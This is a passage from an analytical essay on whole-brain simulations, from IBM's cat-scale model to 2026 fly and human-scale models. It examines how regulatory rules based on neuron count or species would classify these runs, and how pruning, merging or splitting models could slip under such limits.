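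Some of the press dropped these qualifications. Scientific American's headline was *IBM Simulates 4.5 percent of the Human Brain, and All of the Cat Brain*, although the model covered only cortex and thalamus. Henry Markram, who led the rival Blue Brain project, sent IBM's chief technology officer an open letter calling the announcement a hoax. Popular Science's *Rat Brain Modelers Denounce IBM’s Cat Brain Simulation* (2009) quotes his charge of "mass deception of the public" and reports his view that the model did not even reach the level of an ant's brain. Futurismic's *IBM cat-brain sim actually a scam?* (2009) quotes his first technical objection, that IBM had used point neurons, with "no branches; no detailed ion channels". Ion channels are the pores in a cell's membrane that let electrical current through.

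Markram was not a neutral judge, because he was building a much more detailed model of a small piece of rat cortex. Earlier in 2009 he had also promised a simulated human brain within ten years, according to Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*. IEEE Spectrum's *The Cat Brain Cliff Notes* (2009) reports that Modha had been careful to tell every journalist who interviewed him that this was a "cat-SCALE simulation" and not a cat brain.

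Markram was right that matching a cat's neuron count is not enough to simulate a cat's brain. His objection that the simulated neurons were too simple had weaker support, because nobody knew which details matter. The neuroscientist Jim Olds told IEEE Spectrum that the essential unit might be the neuron, the ion channel or something else, and that the field had no theory for choosing between them. According to the article, no one could yet simulate even a fruit fly reacting to a drink of sugar water.

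The label "cat-scale" depended on the neuron estimates of the time. A later count put a cat's cortex at about 250 million neurons, and by that count IBM's model had several times as many.

In 2006 IBM's team simulated 8 million neurons, which it called 40% of mouse scale, and in 2007 about 56 million, which it called rat scale. The example size rule would have allowed the first simulation and forbidden the second. Both used the same sort of simple neuron with statistical wiring, and there is no reason to think the larger one was any closer to feeling something.

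### Six times the human count

In 2012 the IBM team used Sequoia, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, to run a model with 530 billion neurons, six times as many as a human has and twice as many as an elephant. *10¹⁴* (Wong, Preissl and colleagues, 2012) reports that the model had 137 trillion synapses and ran 1,542 times slower than real time. Each experiment simulated half a second of activity, which takes about 13 minutes at that speed.

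The program imitated TrueNorth, a computer chip that IBM was designing, rather than biological neurons. Preissl, Wong and colleagues (2012) write in *Compass* that they wanted brain-like functions from it and did not intend to model the brain. The long-distance connections followed a map of 77 regions of the macaque monkey's brain, with random connections inside each region. Each synapse was a single bit, either on or off. Modha (2012) later clarified in his blog post about the run that the team had not built a biologically realistic simulation of the complete human brain.

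The title *10¹⁴* refers to 100 trillion synapses, the target DARPA had set with the human brain in mind. The model needed far more neurons than a human brain to reach that number, because each had only 256 synapses, compared with up to 10,000 in a brain. The Sequoia model would therefore count as much bigger than a human brain under a limit on neurons, but about the same size under a limit on synapses.

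### Models built from human brain scans

The next human-sized models based some of their structure on data from living people. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2024) describes the Digital Brain, a model from Fudan University in Shanghai with 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses. It ran on 14,012 graphics processors, 65 to 119 times slower than real time, depending on how often the neurons fired.

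The team used magnetic resonance scans of one author's brain to divide it into 23,863 small blocks, called voxels. The model placed an average of about 3.6 million neurons in each voxel, with the number determined by the amount of grey matter there. A second type of scan, which tracks how water diffuses along nerve fibres, gave the probability of a connection between any two voxels. The program used those probabilities to connect individual neurons at random. All the neurons were integrate-and-fire neurons, which add up their input and emit a spike when the total passes a limit.

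Lu and colleagues then compared the model with the author's functional scans, which measure changes in blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity. At rest, the average correlation between the two was 0.93. An algorithm kept adjusting the strength of the model's synapses to follow the same signals, which makes this result less impressive.

They also tested the model on a task in which the author rated how pleasant he found 30 pictures. The team worked out what input to the model's visual cortex would reproduce the activity in his own, fed that in instead of the pictures, and let the activity spread. Across the whole brain, the correlation with his scans fell to 0.52. A formula fitted to his real brain activity then converted the model's activity into predicted ratings, which had a correlation of 0.575 with his actual ones. The model evidently carried some information from the visual cortex to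 other regions in a realistic way, but it had no preferences of its own about the pictures.

The team fitted the model using a version with only 200 million neurons and 100 synapses per neuron. Larger networks with the same structure gave highly consistent scan signals, so a 430-fold difference in neuron count made little difference to the evidence that the model resembled a brain. In related work, the group did find that larger models matched the scans better, so scale may matter, but blood-oxygen signals average over so many cells that they are a poor test of whether it does.

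Lu, Du and colleagues (2022) list the model's omissions in an earlier version of the article, posted under the same title. The model lacks the signal delays of real nerve fibres and most types of ion channel, and its synapses do not change with learning. In their commentary *On the path toward brain-scale simulations*, Wang and Aimone (2024) estimate that the model has roughly a tenth as many synapses as a human brain. They expect that adding learning and branching neurons would greatly increase the computing resources needed for a run, even with the same number of neurons.

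CerebroSim, from Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou, followed in September 2026. Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CerebroSim*, report simulating 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 of the nodes, or separate computers, that make up LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. The program sustained 24 quadrillion operations per second. The method resembles the Digital Brain's in that it uses integrate-and-fire neurons, and scans determine how many neurons each voxel gets and how strongly voxels connect. CerebroSim does include delays, but it draws both the delays and the synaptic strengths at random from a bell-shaped distribution. The synapses never change, because Feng and colleagues think biologists know too little about learning to set rules for it across a whole brain.

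The team simulated a resting brain in a normal and an epileptic state. Feng and colleagues show, as an example, the spikes of 5,638 neurons from four voxels of the cortex that processes touch. Firing is steady in the normal version and more clustered and irregular in the epileptic one. The difference is plausible, but they do not compare it with recordings from patients, and they acknowledge an apparent mismatch between the output of such simulations and functional brain scans. There is less evidence that CerebroSim resembles a real person's brain than there is for the Digital Brain, although CerebroSim has twice as many synapses.

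A human-sized model can leave out the parts of the brain that seem to matter for consciousness. A paper abstract reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation describes a simulation of a human-scale cerebellum that ran 578 times slower than real time on Japan's K computer. The model had about 68 billion neurons, thousands of times more than the example size rule would allow, yet people born without a cerebellum are plainly conscious.

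### Counting synapses that nobody stores

CerebroSim's 100 trillion synapses may never have existed in memory all at once. A program normally stores a list of each neuron's synapses and looks it up when the neuron fires. Feng and colleagues describe an alternative in which the program feeds the neuron's identification number and a few other values into a random-number generator. The generator is deterministic, so the same starting values (the "seed") always produce the same list of target neurons, strengths and delays. The program delivers the spike to those targets, discards the list, and recreates it if the neuron fires again.

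In a test on 144 nodes covering 0.78% of the brain's regions, this scheme cut memory use to about 22% of the original. Feng and colleagues don't specify whether the full run stored its synapses or regenerated them. LineShine had enough memory for either, since the nodes in the run had over 10 petabytes, or about 100 bytes per synapse. Izhikevich could not store a quadrillion synapses on his 27 processors, so he regenerated the connections for every simulated millisecond.

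An inspector enforcing a synapse limit could get very different counts for the same run. The model's rules define 100 trillion connections. With regeneration, the computer's memory holds only an index for recreating the list of connections. The number of synapses the computer generates in a given second depends on which neurons fire, and it never generates synapses for a neuron that stays silent.

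The synapse counts for the other large runs are also ambiguous. The Sequoia model consisted of 2.08 billion identical blocks, each with a grid of 256 input lines crossing 256 neurons. The reported 137 trillion synapses equals the total number of crossings, including those where the bit is zero and no signal can pass. For the Digital Brain, Lu and colleagues give an average of 1,000 inputs for each neuron in the cortex and 100 for each in the cerebellum. Multiplying these by the neuron counts gives about 24 trillion synapses, half the published total. Perhaps each connection is counted twice because it acts through two kinds of receptor.

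Estimates of the number of synapses in the human brain also vary. Wong and colleagues cite estimates of 60 trillion and 240 trillion from two textbooks, while Wang and Aimone use a quadrillion. A model with 100 trillion synapses has more than a human brain by the lowest of these estimates and a tenth as many by the highest.

A rule could remove some of this ambiguity by counting every pair of neurons between which a signal could pass, whether or not the computer stores the connection. Neuron counts are less ambiguous, because the program has to track each neuron's changing voltage. Counts of synapses that learn are also less ambiguous, because the original seed can't recreate a synapse that has changed through use, so the program must store the change.

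However, a computer's memory doesn't reliably indicate how many neurons it can simulate. The Digital Brain fitted an average of about 6 million neurons on each 16-gigabyte processor, or roughly 2.6 kilobytes per neuron, well below the 15 to 30 kilobytes that Zanichelli and colleagues estimate for a mouse neuron. Lu and colleagues ran networks of up to 10 million neurons on a single graphics processor, so a laboratory wouldn't need a supercomputer to reach the example limit.

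### Nine million detailed neurons

The most detailed of the large simulations of mammal brains falls just under that limit. In November 2025, the Allen Institute in Seattle and Japanese researchers presented a simulation of the whole mouse cortex on the supercomputer Fugaku, with about 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses. According to the Allen Institute's announcement (Dueweke, 2025), the model simulates ion flow and voltage in many separate compartments of each neuron's branches. The neurons' shapes and electrical properties come from the institute's database of real cells, and the connections among 86 cortical regions come from its atlas of mouse brain wiring.

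This is the type of detail that Markram accused IBM of leaving out, and it takes a lot of compute to simulate. The simulation used 145,728 of Fugaku's nodes, so each handled about 62 neurons, compared with 4.7 million per node in CerebroSim. The machines differ, but most of the gap comes from how much each model computes per neuron.

The example size rule does not account for how detailed a model is. It allows both the Fugaku model and IBM's 2006 model of 8 million simple neurons, but it forbids a network of 11 million of the crudest units available. Whether the rule allows the Fugaku model also depends on the neuron count its makers chose. A model that used the earlier estimate of 14 million neurons for a mouse's cortex would break the rule.

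The Fugaku model covers only the mouse cortex in a resting state, with no brainstem, body or senses. Mice bred without a cortex can still walk, mate and sleep, so the model represents roughly the part those mice lack and none of the parts that let them do these things. If Merker is right that basic feeling arises in the brainstem, the model leaves out the part most important for feeling.

### Fly models with real wiring

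In 2024, fifteen years after IEEE Spectrum's remark about flies and sugar water, Philip Shiu and colleagues published in *Nature* a simulation of the fruit fly's brain that could reproduce the beginnings of that reaction. The simulation had more than 125,000 neurons and about 50 million synapses. It had less than a ten-thousandth of the neurons in IBM's cat-scale model, but its wiring came from the connectome of an actual fly.

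The model's neurons are integrate-and-fire neurons with identical properties, as simple as the ones Markram mocked, and the number of synapses between two cells sets the strength of their connection. When the researchers activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to the neurons that extend the fly's mouthparts. The model also predicted which other cells would take part in feeding and in cleaning the antennae, and experiments on living flies confirmed many of these predictions. For these behaviours, at least, accurate wiring was more useful than detailed neuron models or a large number of neurons.

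The model has serious gaps. Its neurons stay silent until someone stimulates them, whereas a living brain is always active. It does not learn, and it lacks the chemical signals that make a hungry fly respond to sugar differently from a full one. Zanichelli and colleagues note that most brain models omit such signals, and that a connectome alone usually contains too little molecular information to add them.

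In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems connected this brain model to a simulated fly body, which walked, groomed itself and fed. The brain model controlled only part of this behaviour. Its connectome stops at the neck, and the circuits that coordinate a fly's legs are in the nerve cord, further down the body. Engineers therefore chose a few of the brain's output neurons and used their activity to steer separate programs that moved the legs. A model based on the newer map of a male fly, which includes the nerve cord, could in principle do without some of these substitutes.

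Models of other small animals also include bodies. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, simulated worms reproduce basic behaviours through a loop between nervous system, body and surroundings, and simulated zebrafish larvae turn to follow a moving scene, as real ones do. All of these models have fewer than 150,000 neurons. The runs described here that behave most like animals are therefore among the least likely to be stopped by a rule based on size.

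### Chips advertised by animal

Some companies and laboratories build neuromorphic computers, whose circuits act as artificial neurons, and compare them with animal brains. Intel's Hala Point, which went to Sandia National Laboratories in 2024, holds up to 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. Intel compared this to an owl's brain or a capuchin monkey's cortex, but said the machine was not intended to model brains.

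Comparisons by neuron count can be misleading even as measures of capacity. In 2009 Modha described the cat-scale simulation as equivalent to 1,000 planned chips, each with a million neurons and 10 billion synapses. The TrueNorth chip that IBM eventually built has a million neurons but only 256 million synapses. Researchers at Sandia needed 12 Intel chips to run the fly connectome, because the fly's wiring fills the space for connections long before the chips run out of neurons. At that rate, Intel's Hala Point, which has 1,152 of these chips, could hold 96 fly connectomes, or about 13 million neurons, slightly over 1% of the advertised number.

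A size rule would have to apply to the network that someone runs on such a machine, not to the machine's advertised capacity. Otherwise it would prohibit using Hala Point for speech recognition.

### How the example rules classify the runs

The example species rule forbids emulating any mammal. The table shows a narrow reading, which covers only models detailed enough to behave like the animal, and a broad reading, which covers any model that uses data from a mammal's brain.

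| Run | Neurons | Synapses | Source of wiring | Neuron model | Learning | Body and behaviour | Size rule | Species rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Izhikevich, 2005 | 100 billion | almost 1 quadrillion | statistics from cat cortex | simple spiking | no | none | forbids | forbids only if broad |
| IBM "mouse-scale", 2006 | 8 million | about 50 billion | statistics from mammal cortex | simple spiking | yes | none | allows | forbids only if broad |
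| IBM "cat-scale", 2009 | 1.6 billion | 8.6 trillion | statistics from cat cortex | simple spiking | yes | none | forbids | forbids only if broad |
| Sequoia, 2012 | 530 billion | 137 trillion | macaque map between regions, random within | simplified integrate-and-fire | no | none | forbids | forbids only if broad |
| Digital Brain, 2024 | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | one man's scans, random within voxels | integrate-and-fire | no | no body; ratings inferred from its activity | forbids | forbids only if broad |
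| Fugaku mouse cortex, 2025 | 9 million | 26 billion | mouse cell database and wiring atlas | many compartments per cell | none reported | none | allows | forbids only if broad |
| CerebroSim, 2026 | 86 billion | 100 trillion | human scans, random within voxels | integrate-and-fire | no | none | forbids | forbids only if broad |
| Fly brain, 2024 | over 125,000 | about 50 million | one fly's connectome | integrate-and-fire | no | no body; predicts feeding and grooming responses | allows | allows |
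| Fly brain with body, 2026 | over 125,000 | about 50 million | one fly's connectome | integrate-and-fire | no | walks, grooms and feeds, with help from other programs | allows | allows |
| Hala Point, 2024 | up to 1.15 billion | up to 128 billion | chosen by the user | digital spiking | optional | depends on use | depends on the network | depends on the network |

The five runs that the size rule forbids are probably all false positives. None of them has a body, a working pain system or any behaviour that would make a living animal a sentience candidate, and two of them covered a second or less of simulated time. Their rhythms and waves resemble those of real brains, but the same waves appear in deep sleep and under anaesthesia, so alone they are weak evidence of experience. Someone who thinks that such activity is enough for experience could be less confident that these runs are false positives.

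### Whether statistical wiring can be "of" a species

The two readings of the species rule give opposite results for every mammal model in the table, so a regulator would have to decide what counts as a model of a particular animal.

The source of the data can't by itself determine which species a simulation represents, because some simulations mix species. Izhikevich's run combined a human neuron count with cat anatomy, and the Sequoia run used a macaque's long-distance connections to link neurons of a kind found in no animal. Izhikevich also built a smaller model with Gerald Edelman that used human fibre tracts, the layered circuits of cat cortex and cell recordings from rats. A ban on any simulation built from mammal data would cover these mixtures without having to assign each one a species, but it would also forbid a student's thousand-neuron model if its connection probabilities came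 from a paper on mice.

The Digital Brain has the best claim to represent a particular person, but very little of it is specific to him. Only 0.72% of the possible pairs of voxels have any connection, which leaves about 4 million measured connection strengths. The model has roughly 10 million synapses for each of those measurements, and a random process filled in the rest. The scans also cannot show which direction signals travel along a fibre. A different random seed would produce a network in which almost every synapse was different but which fit the scans about as well, and neither network would contain the man's memories.

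This sort of randomness would destroy what makes the fly model useful. If someone kept the number of connections between each pair of regions but shuffled which cells they joined, the model would still have a fly's neuron count and average wiring. But the neurons that sense sugar would no longer have any special route to the mouthparts, and the model would stop predicting how a fly feeds.

Mammals complicate the argument because two mice do not share the same wiring cell by cell. Genes could not specify billions of individual synapses, so much of what is typical of a mouse's cortex must be statistical. A model with fine enough statistics, down to which types of cell connect in which layer of which region, might therefore work as a typical mouse cortex does without copying any one mouse. The scale that Zanichelli and colleagues use has four levels: artificial wiring, simple statistical rules,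 complex statistical rules and an accurate connectome. They require the fourth level for even a minimal emulation, and the Fugaku model is at the third.

None of the mammal models is an emulation by their standard, and the narrow reading allows them all. This is reasonable for the models so far, but the standard may be too strict for a rule about suffering. If the general plan of a mammal's brain is enough for pain, a model with the right plan and random details could feel pain without the memories or skills of any actual animal. Testing whether the model behaves like a mouse would help, but someone would have to run the model to find out.

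Anton Arkhipov, who worked on the Fugaku model, says that the Allen Institute is now moving from single brain areas to the entire mouse brain. A mouse brain has 70 million neurons, so such a model would have seven times as many as the example size rule allows. It would also include a brainstem. Unless a mouse connectome is completed first, the model's makers will have to fill in much of the wiring from statistics, and they could then truthfully tell a regulator that it was not an emulation of a mouse.

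## Reduced and mixed models that fall below a limit

A laboratory could get a model of the whole mouse brain under the example size limit in four ways. It could remove whole regions, thin out neurons or synapses throughout, replace groups of neurons with a single equation or a trained network, or divide the brain among several linked programs.

Neuroscientists already silence regions to learn what those regions do, delete connections to make two networks comparable, simplify neurons to save computing time, and spread large models over thousands of processors because no single processor could hold them. These are ordinary reasons, so a regulator would learn very little by asking a laboratory about its motives. It matters more whether the smaller model keeps whatever made the original a concern.

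### Removing regions from a mouse brain

Verasztó, Roussel and colleagues (2026), in *A multimodal spatial atlas of transcriptomic, morphological, and electrophysiological cell type densities*, scaled their map of the mouse brain to a total of 70.9 million neurons, with 41.8 million in the cerebellum, 12.6 million in the cortex and 16.4 million elsewhere. Removing the cerebellum leaves 29.1 million, nearly three times the example limit. Removing the cortex as well leaves 16.4 million, which is still too many. The cortex alone is also over the limit, with 12.6 million neurons on these figures and about 14 million on the estimate used earlier. The laboratory would have to discard 86% of the brain's neurons to get the model under the limit.

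The model falls below the limit much sooner with a lower published neuron count. *The Absolute Number of Oligodendrocytes in the Adult Mouse Brain* gives region-by-region averages from 11 mice that add up to 50.4 million neurons. The table subtracts regions from that total.

| Regions left out of the model | Neurons remaining | Example size rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.4 million | forbids |
| Cerebellum | 18.4 million | forbids |
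| Cerebellum and olfactory bulb (which processes smell) | 12.8 million | forbids |
| Cerebellum, olfactory bulb and half the cortex | just under 10 million | allows |
| Cerebellum, olfactory bulb and brainstem | 9.4 million | allows |
| Cerebellum, olfactory bulb, all the cortex and hippocampus | 6.4 million | allows |

The model with half a cortex is the most troubling of the three that pass. People can lose any one of the missing parts, or be born without it, and still be conscious. But the evidence covers each loss separately, and a brain missing all three parts might work much worse than those cases suggest.

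The smallest model is 3.6 million neurons below the limit. It resembles the mice bred without a cortex, but it also lacks a cerebellum. It would probably move clumsily and learn little, though on Merker's view it would still have the part of the brain that matters most for feeling.

The model without a brainstem is harder to judge. Its cortex might never reach a waking state, which normally depends on the brainstem. But a programmer can keep simulated neurons active by giving each a constant background input, as Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues did in *ApproxBrain* (2026) for a model of a fly's nervous system. That one added number might partly replace the function of the 3.4 million missing neurons. It is unclear whether a cortex kept active in this way would be more like a waking or a comatose one.

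A laboratory could defend the lower total in good faith. *When larger brains do not have more neurons* (Herculano-Houzel, Messeder and colleagues, 2015) reported an average of 47.5 million neurons in mice, excluding the olfactory bulb. *A Cell Atlas for the Mouse Brain* (Erö, Gewaltig and colleagues, 2018) noted that neuron numbers existed for only about 4% of the brain's regions and that estimates often differed threefold. Newer methods haven't settled the count. Verasztó and colleagues' unscaled data had only 3.5 million neurons in the cerebellum, where tightly packed cells are hard to tell apart, and 29 million in the cortex, more than twice the figure they scaled it to.

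Individual mice also differ. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues examined 19 males born in the same week and found between 7.3 and 12.9 million neurons in the cortex and hippocampus together, with an average of 9.9 million. The example size rule would therefore allow a model of these regions for one mouse and forbid it for another.

### Thinning out neurons and synapses

Some models can lose nearly all their neurons and still perform the task being studied. Mahdavi and colleagues worked with a published simulation of the fly's nerve cord, in which a pulse of current into one neuron makes a network of 4,604 neurons produce a walking rhythm. Pugliese and colleagues had already cut this network to 148 neurons: the stimulated neuron, 144 motor neurons that drive muscles, and three interneurons that carry signals between other neurons.

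Mahdavi and colleagues ran the small circuit with 32 new random settings of the model's parameters, and it kept the rhythm every time. Removing any one of the three interneurons stopped the rhythm in all 32 runs, as did swapping one for its counterpart on the other side of the body. Circuits of 221 neurons worked if and only if they included the right three interneurons.

The network could therefore lose 97% of its neurons with little effect on the rhythm, but removing any one of the remaining neurons would disrupt it. An inspector could learn almost nothing from a neuron count about whether a given version could still walk.

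In the larger network, the frequency of the rhythm changes with the strength of the stimulus, but in the 148-neuron circuit it reportedly does not. A test that only checked for a rhythm would miss this loss. The reduced circuit also depends on the task. When the researchers searched for a small circuit for each of two tasks, the best ones they found had 155 and 149 neurons and shared only three of the 11 neurons that the search had been free to leave out.

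The team also cut a model of a male fly's entire brain and nerve cord from 176,422 neurons to 18,845. All but 93 of the remaining neurons were sensory and motor neurons that the search was not allowed to remove. The team allowed the model's score to fall by up to 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1, which makes the reduction less impressive.

Each of these searches needed a score to show whether a smaller version was still good enough, but no such score exists for pain. A laboratory that pruned a mouse brain model, using walking as the score, might remove the capacity for pain or leave it intact, and would have no way to tell which.

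The search could also cause harm. Even the team's quickest method had to test between 66 and 97 versions of the walking network to reach 148 neurons. If the original were a mouse emulation that could suffer, many of the damaged trial versions might suffer too. *From Structure to Self* (Koene, 2025) lists discarding imperfect emulations during development among the field's ethical problems. A strict size limit would give laboratories a reason to produce more imperfect emulations.

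Synapses are at least as easy to remove as neurons. *Effective pruning of task-trained recurrent neural networks using noisy fluctuations* (2026) analyses a rule that decides at random whether to keep each connection, with odds that depend on the connection's strength and on how the activity of the two neurons varies. The rule then strengthens the surviving connections to compensate, and is meant to preserve the network's activity whatever task the network performs. Growing brains also prune their synapses, so there is a biological precedent for pruning a brain model.

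*Measuring Robustness and Efficiency in a Connectome-Constrained Fly Visual System Model* (2026) cut a trained vision network from 7.51 million connections to 1.51 million and then retrained it. This was done for a routine comparison with a network based on the fly's actual wiring, so that both would have the same number of connections. A limit of 2 million synapses would have forbidden the original network but allowed the reduced one.

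Good performance after pruning doesn't show that a model is still close to the animal. In *Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system* (2026), randomised networks with pruned connections recognised shapes more accurately than the fly's own wiring did.

A model can also lose much of its ability without losing any neurons. In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) put a model of 172,433 fly neurons in a simulated body and let it search for odour sources. The model reached 95% of them. When the researchers shuffled the wiring but kept each neuron's number of connections, it reached 18%.

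Disabling the mushroom body, which stores memories of odours, reduced the success rate to 11%. The mushroom body's main cells and output neurons make up less than 3% of the model. The study's design partly explains this drop, because the researchers used the mushroom body's output to steer the simulated fly.

### When one unit stands for many neurons, or many for one

In the best-known experiment on replacing a neuron, from 2021, Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London started with a very detailed simulation of one large cell from a rat's cortex. They generated more than 200 hours of simulated activity and trained artificial networks to predict, to the millisecond, when the cell would fire (Beniaguev 2023, *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers*).

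A network with seven layers of 128 units succeeded, using the previous 153 milliseconds of input. It accounted for about 95% of the variation in the cell's voltage between spikes and ran several orders of magnitude faster than the detailed simulation. Imitating an integrate-and-fire neuron took only one hidden unit. Most of the cortical cell's complexity came from NMDA receptors, whose response to a chemical signal depends on the voltage around them. Without them, a single layer of 128 units was enough.

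The network that models each cell has seven layers of 128 units, or 896 units in total. If an inspector counted each unit as a neuron, only about 11,000 of these cells would fit under the example limit of 10 million neurons. Counting each network as one neuron would allow 10 million cells, with almost 9 billion units in total.

A later design makes the count still more arbitrary. *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (2023) describes a single, more elaborate unit with its own internal memory. This unit matched the firing of the same type of cortical cell with a few thousand adjustable parameters, while the earlier kind of network needed millions.

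Builders can choose how much of a model's complexity to put inside each unit. Spieler, Martius and Levina (2026), in *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons*, trained networks to predict the next character in Wikipedia text and varied the number and complexity of the units separately. With the total number of parameters fixed, the best networks had an intermediate number of units of intermediate complexity. A limit on neurons would push builders towards fewer, more complex units, and the resulting model might be as capable as the one the limit ruled out.

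Units can also stand for whole populations of neurons. An influential 2008 roadmap for the field listed eleven levels of detail, from individual molecules to a single equation for an entire population (Linssen and Koene, 2025, *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*). The atlas by Verasztó and colleagues divides the mouse brain into 677 regions. A model with one equation per region would represent all 70.9 million neurons with 677 units, so a size rule could not rely on "one neuron" having a fixed meaning.

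A rule cannot specify a minimum level of detail because scientists do not know which details an emulation needs. Zanichelli and colleagues call this a "central, unresolved question". Linssen and Koene report that errors grow gradually as modellers simplify a neuron's branches, and that there is no established rule for when to stop simplifying. *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (2026) argues optimistically that relatively few biological details constrain the algorithms a brain can use.

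The fly model built by Minnick and colleagues suggests that a few specific details can matter a great deal, since the researchers fixed two faults in it without changing the number of neurons. In a living fly, an odour activates 5 to 10% of the mushroom body's main cells. In the model, any odour activated about 68% of them until the researchers cut one class of synapse to 15% of its original strength. The signal for an escape jump also failed to reach the neuron that drives the jump muscle until they added an electrical connection that the wiring map leaves out.

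Merging neurons into populations probably preserves a brain's overall response but loses how it routes particular inputs. *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* (2026) compared the wiring of a fly larva's brain with scrambled versions that kept the number and strength of each neuron's connections. These were enough to determine the brain's overall response, but the routing of particular inputs depended on the exact wiring, which a population equation would average away. If pain depends on such routing, a model of 677 equations is unlikely to feel any.

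### Chalmers's argument from gradual replacement

In 1995 the philosopher David Chalmers argued that replacing neurons would not remove experience. He imagined replacing a person's neurons one at a time with chips that respond to every input exactly as the originals did. The person's behaviour would never change, because the remaining neurons would keep receiving the same signals.

If the all-chip brain at the end feels nothing, experience must either vanish at one particular replacement or fade along the way. It is hard to believe that experience could depend on a single neuron. But if it faded, the person would at some stage see dull pink while sincerely believing that they saw bright red, even though nothing was wrong with their reasoning. Chalmers finds this so implausible that he concludes the all-chip brain has the same experiences as the original.

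One reply is that people can be badly mistaken about their own experience, as when some patients blinded by brain damage insist that they can see. The parallel is not close, because those patients have damaged brains and the person with the chips functions normally throughout. Chalmers's argument may be weaker for a mouse. If a mouse has no beliefs about its own experience, that experience could fade without making any belief false, and the absurd result he relies on would not arise. His defenders can answer that if chips preserve experience in people, it would be strange if they didn't in mice.

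Chalmers's conclusion applies to systems that keep the brain's fine-grained organisation, meaning the same parts, with the same possible states, affecting one another in the same ways. Software that represents each neuron separately might meet this condition. Merging neurons breaks it, because a trained network that replaces 1,000 neurons keeps only the group's effects on the rest of the brain and loses the neurons' individual states.

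However, the thought experiment seems to work just as well when the chips are merged, because the person's behaviour still never changes and a gradual loss of experience should seem just as implausible. Someone could keep merging chips until only one component was left, such as an enormous table that lists what to do after every possible history of inputs. Ned Block described a machine like this in 1981 to show that intelligent behaviour isn't enough for intelligence. Few philosophers think such a table would feel anything.

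Anyone who accepts both the thought experiment and Block's example must conclude either that the table feels everything the person felt, or that experience can disappear during the merging while behaviour stays the same. The second is more plausible, and it means that removing causal parts may remove experience without any outwardly visible difference.

Merging can remove feedback loops, as Beniaguev's network shows on a small scale. In the detailed cell model, voltage and the NMDA receptors affect each other, but signals pass through the trained network's layers in one direction only. Losing this loop probably doesn't matter for a single cell. Replacing a whole region of cortex with a one-way network, though, would remove feedback that is necessary for consciousness according to some theories. Under integrated information theory, such a network would have a Φ of zero even if it were built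 as a physical circuit.

Koene points out that emulation assumes "scale separation", meaning that some level of detail captures what matters and modellers can safely ignore everything finer. A merged model needs a stronger version of this assumption because it also discards the individual neurons. Merging might therefore make a model less likely to suffer, but the reduced neuron count is not evidence that it has. A merged model of 1 million units could be a harmless imitation of a mouse or could preserve nearly everything that matters.

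### Dividing one brain among several programs

All the largest simulations already run as many linked parts. CerebroSim and the Digital Brain averaged fewer than 10 million neurons per node or processor, so both human-sized runs would fall below the example limit if it applied to each part separately.

The mouse brain is easier to divide. If it has 50.4 million neurons, one program could run the cortex and hippocampus and another the brainstem, thalamus and basal ganglia, with about 6.4 million neurons in each program. A third could run the olfactory bulb, and the cerebellum would need four more. If the seven programs passed spikes to one another at the right moments in simulated time, every neuron would receive the same input as in a single program, so a functionalist would have no reason to expect a different experience.

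A rule could close this gap by adding up the neurons in programs that pass signals directly between neurons, without going through the animals' senses and bodies. Adding up all programs that exchange signals would be too broad, because emulated animals that see each other in a virtual cage also exchange signals, and 11 honeybees in a shared virtual hive would exceed the limit. The narrower rule would still count two separate brains together if a researcher linked them with a few artificial connections, but this seems an acceptable drawback.

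The rule would also have to cover the whole run rather than any one moment. A laboratory could load one part of the brain into memory, simulate it for a thousandth of a second, save the result and load the next part. The computer would never hold more than 10 million neurons at once, but it would eventually simulate the whole brain.

### Simulated chimeras

Combining species is much easier in software than by surgery, because a programmer doesn't have to wait for human neurons to mature. A laboratory could start with the 6.4-million-neuron mouse model in the table and add a module of 3.6 million human cortical neurons, close to the number in the xenocortical mice. The combined model would just meet the example size limit.

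The example species rule is hard to apply to this model, even though both of its sources are mammals. The makers could say that it isn't an emulation of a mouse, because it has no mouse cortex, and that it isn't an emulation of a human. No other mammal has such a brain either. Without a clause on mixtures, the rule could permit a model that combines parts of two forbidden animals.

A rule that protected only primates would be harder to apply to this model, since 36% of its neurons would follow human data. That percentage is weak evidence of what the model might feel. A module built from human data but connected to a mouse's brainstem and body would receive signals unlike any in a human life, so there is no good reason to expect its experience to be human, though it might still feel pain as a mouse does.

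A laboratory could also get around a species rule by averaging the cell densities and connection probabilities of a mouse, a rat and a rabbit, which would produce a model of a generic small mammal that matches none of them. Forbidding all averages would go too far, because the standard picture of a mouse brain is itself an average. The atlas by Verasztó and colleagues draws on stained slices from 734 brains, images of gene activity and recordings of cells from two areas of the cortex. A model built from it would still count as a mouse in any useful sense. It is much less clear how to classify a model that is 60% mouse and 40% lizard.

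### Possible repairs

The simplest way to fix a size rule for merged models is to count each unit as the number of neurons it replaces. A network trained to imitate 1,000 neurons would count as 1,000, and Beniaguev's network would count as one. But the 677-equation mouse model would count as 70.9 million, so the revised rule would forbid one of the crudest possible models of a mouse. It also wouldn't count removed regions, because no unit replaces them, so the 6.4-million-neuron mouse model would still pass.

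A species rule could classify a mixed model by its most protected component. It would then forbid both the mouse model with a human module and the model averaged from three mammals, whatever their makers called them. But it would also catch trivial borrowing, so a fly model that used the properties of one ion channel measured in mice would count as a mouse model. The rule could ignore anything smaller than a working brain region, but someone would then have to define a working region, perhaps with another neuron count.

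Another option is to classify a model by the species that most of its data came from. Laboratories already keep records of their sources, so an inspector could check them. But a laboratory could make a mouse model count as a fish by adding several million fish neurons that do very little. A fish model with a small mouse pain pathway would also count as a fish, although the pathway might be the part most likely to matter. Training also makes origins harder to trace. Beniaguev's network learned from a simulation of a rat's cell, so nobody measured any of its connection strengths in a rat.

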